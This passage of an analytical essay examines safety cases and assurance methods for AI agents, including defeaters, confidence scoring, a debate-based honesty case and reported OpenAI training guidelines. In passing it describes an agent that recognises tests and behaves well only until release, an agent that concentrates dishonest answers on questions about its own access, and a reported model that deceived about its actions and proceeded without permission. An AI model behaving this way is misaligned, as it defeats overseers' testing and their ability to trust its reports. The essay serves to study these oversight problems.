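Bloomfield and Rushby divide the traditional process for critical systems into eight steps, and find that Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal covers three: describing the environment, writing safety requirements, and verification. The proposal doesn't explicitly address hazard analysis, checking that the requirements deal with every hazard, or the overall case, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider the most difficult and failure-prone parts. They allow that the missing steps may be implicit. Dalrymple and colleagues do ask for collective deliberation about the specification, but a team could deliberate and still have no procedure for discovering that an access token was too powerful.

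They regard an analytic argument as generally stronger than a probabilistic one. Their example is the unfounded fear that a civil reactor could explode like a nuclear bomb. Showing that the core doesn't contain enough fissile material is much more convincing than calculating that a meltdown is very unlikely to produce a critical arrangement. For the server agent, the equivalent would be to show that it has no way to get a credential for the database.

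### How Assurance 2.0 handles doubts

Bloomfield and Rushby set out their own method, Assurance 2.0, in a 2020 manifesto of the same name. Each step of the argument should be deductive, meaning that if the lower claims are true, the higher one must be too. If the lower claims don't guarantee the higher one by themselves, the argument's author adds a *side-claim* so that together they do.

Suppose the company argues that its agent does customers no harm because it neither deletes nor leaks records. This conclusion needs a side-claim that deletion and leaking are the only ways the agent could harm customers. An unlisted harm would make the side-claim false. Assurance 2.0 can't make it true, but it requires somebody to write it down, and a reviewer who reads it may well think of a counterexample.

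The method also separates what a test measured from what people infer from it. "The agent completed 3,000 tasks without an observed failure" is a measured claim. "The agent is safe to use on our servers" is the useful one. To judge how well evidence $E$ supports a useful claim $C$, an assessor can calculate

$$\log \frac{\Pr[E \mid C]}{\Pr[E \mid \text{not } C]}.$$

Suppose $C$ is the claim that the agent fails once in 100,000 tasks. If the alternative is that it fails once in 1,000, then 3,000 clean tasks are about 19.5 times more likely under $C$, which is good evidence for $C$ over that alternative. If the alternative is an agent that recognises every test and behaves well until it is released, the clean tasks are at least as likely under the alternative as under $C$, so the logarithm is zero or slightly negative and the test doesn't support the company's claim over that alternative.

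A *defeater* is a recorded doubt about any part of the argument, such as "the agent could tell that these were tests". Whoever maintains the case must refute it with further argument and evidence, or accept it as a residual risk. Refuted defeaters stay on file so that later reviewers can see which doubts have already been considered.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the method to advanced AI and sorts the doubts that remain. They can concern the logic of the argument, the quality of the evidence, or reasoning steps that are valid but unsound in the context of use. The paper also adds *contextual doubt*, which comes from circumstances outside the developer's control. The new storage system would be an example, and one way to manage such a doubt is to monitor the safety case while the agent is in use.

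*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a score called the *Baconian probability*, which records how many of the identified doubts about an assurance case a team has resolved. A score of 9|10 means that the team has resolved nine of ten doubts, not that it can be 90% confident. The tenth doubt may be the only one that matters, and the team could reach 19|20 by adding ten trivial doubts and answering them. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) restates Bloomfield and Rushby's position that no single measurement can capture confidence. They look separately at the argument for the claim, the doubts raised against it, and the doubts that remain.

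Recording a doubt doesn't make it acceptable. Assessors are supposed to consider how many residual doubts there are and how much risk each carries, and to eliminate all but the negligible ones. A 1% chance of losing the database would hardly be negligible. The whole argument should also be *indefeasible*, meaning that the assessors can't conceive of new information that would change their judgement. But people can fail to conceive of something because it is impossible or because they lack imagination, so an unlisted harm can still occur after an argument meets this standard.

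### Safety cases for frontier AI

Safety cases for the most advanced models use numbers, but usually rely on other claims to make the numbers sufficient. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) considers a hypothetical AI agent trained through debate to be honest. The case has four main claims: the agent has become good at the debate game, this skill implies that it is mostly honest, its honesty won't decline much during deployment, and its deployment setting can tolerate some errors.

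The argument depends heavily on the last claim. An agent that is honest in 99.9% of 10,000 answers still gives ten dishonest ones. The company may never notice if these are scattered at random over routine questions, but the same error rate could be disastrous if the agent saves them for the ten questions about whether it is safe to give it more access. The sketch sets out open research problems that would have to be solved before its argument became compelling, and this kind of selection seems to be among the harder things to rule out.

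Other cases make comparisons. Lee and colleagues explain that assessors often have no correct answers to test an AI system against, so the assessors argue instead that it is no worse than the people or software it replaces. This can be a sensible basis for a decision, but if nobody ever certified the old system, the new one is being compared to an unknown level of safety. Lee and colleagues also note that a supplier may update the underlying model without giving the system's owner a say, and the evidence then describes a model that is no longer in use.

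OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines cover only the reinforcement learning stage, not a model's later use inside or outside the company. OpenAI asks developers to document a model's alignment, its containment and the monitoring of its actions before training begins. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, says that the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist would review the safety case, and each could veto the training run. A run would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time.

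The reported guidelines include blocking thresholds for how often a model recognises that it is being tested, but no overall limit on the probability of harm. They are closer to Bloomfield and Rushby's idea of a recorded judgement than to a quantitative guarantee. They also call for written dissents, in which people imagine in advance how the run could go wrong, and for a complete account of the residual risks. thezvi welcomes the list but worries that it relies on enumerating risks, and doubts that meeting every item would be a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. The problem of unlisted harm remains, since a team can list only the residual risks it has thought of.

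An estimate can affect whether a model is released when somebody has the authority to act on it. In the same week, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and pressed ahead with tasks without asking for permission. OpenAI already knew how to look for these failures. By November, it reported that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage. It also said the Hugging Face incident had shown why it shouldn't rely on sandboxes alone. These are the company's own descriptions, and outsiders would need to see the safety cases to judge their arguments.

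### Whether safety cases invite confirmation bias

Leveson, who analysed the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, objects to safety cases because they require engineers to argue that a system is safe. Engineers with that task will look for evidence of safety and will usually find some, but they discover hazards by trying to show that a system is *unsafe*. On this view, a quantitative guarantee could reduce safety, because an impressive figure such as one in a billion gives people a reason to stop looking for hazards.

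Bloomfield and Rushby accept much of this. They name complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards in assurance, and would like people to use safety cases with more scepticism than they often do. They reply that a better method can build the search for faults into the safety case. Defeaters make doubts part of the argument. An assessor can also start from the claim that the system is unsafe and try to refute it, or commission a separate *counter-case* against deployment.

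The reply answers the objection to the form of a safety case better than it answers the one about people. A team under pressure to release its agent can write defeaters that it already knows how to refute, and will struggle to write one about a harm it hasn't imagined. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend adding independent reviewers who hold different opinions. They base their support for the method on long experience with critical systems, not on an experiment that compares teams with and without defeaters.

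Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could plant a serious flaw in a safety case, such as a backup that the agent can delete, and count how many reviewers find it under each method. As with the planted harms used to test assessors, a good result would show that reviewers can find the kinds of flaws the researchers thought to plant.

OpenAI's proposal has a similar weakness. It would hold the managers who run the training responsible for the safety case, and make this part of their performance reviews. That gives them a reason to take safety seriously, but also to present a reassuring case. Much would depend on whether the head of safety could use the veto without being punished for it, and on whether the people writing the dissents answered to someone other than the managers whose training run they might stop.
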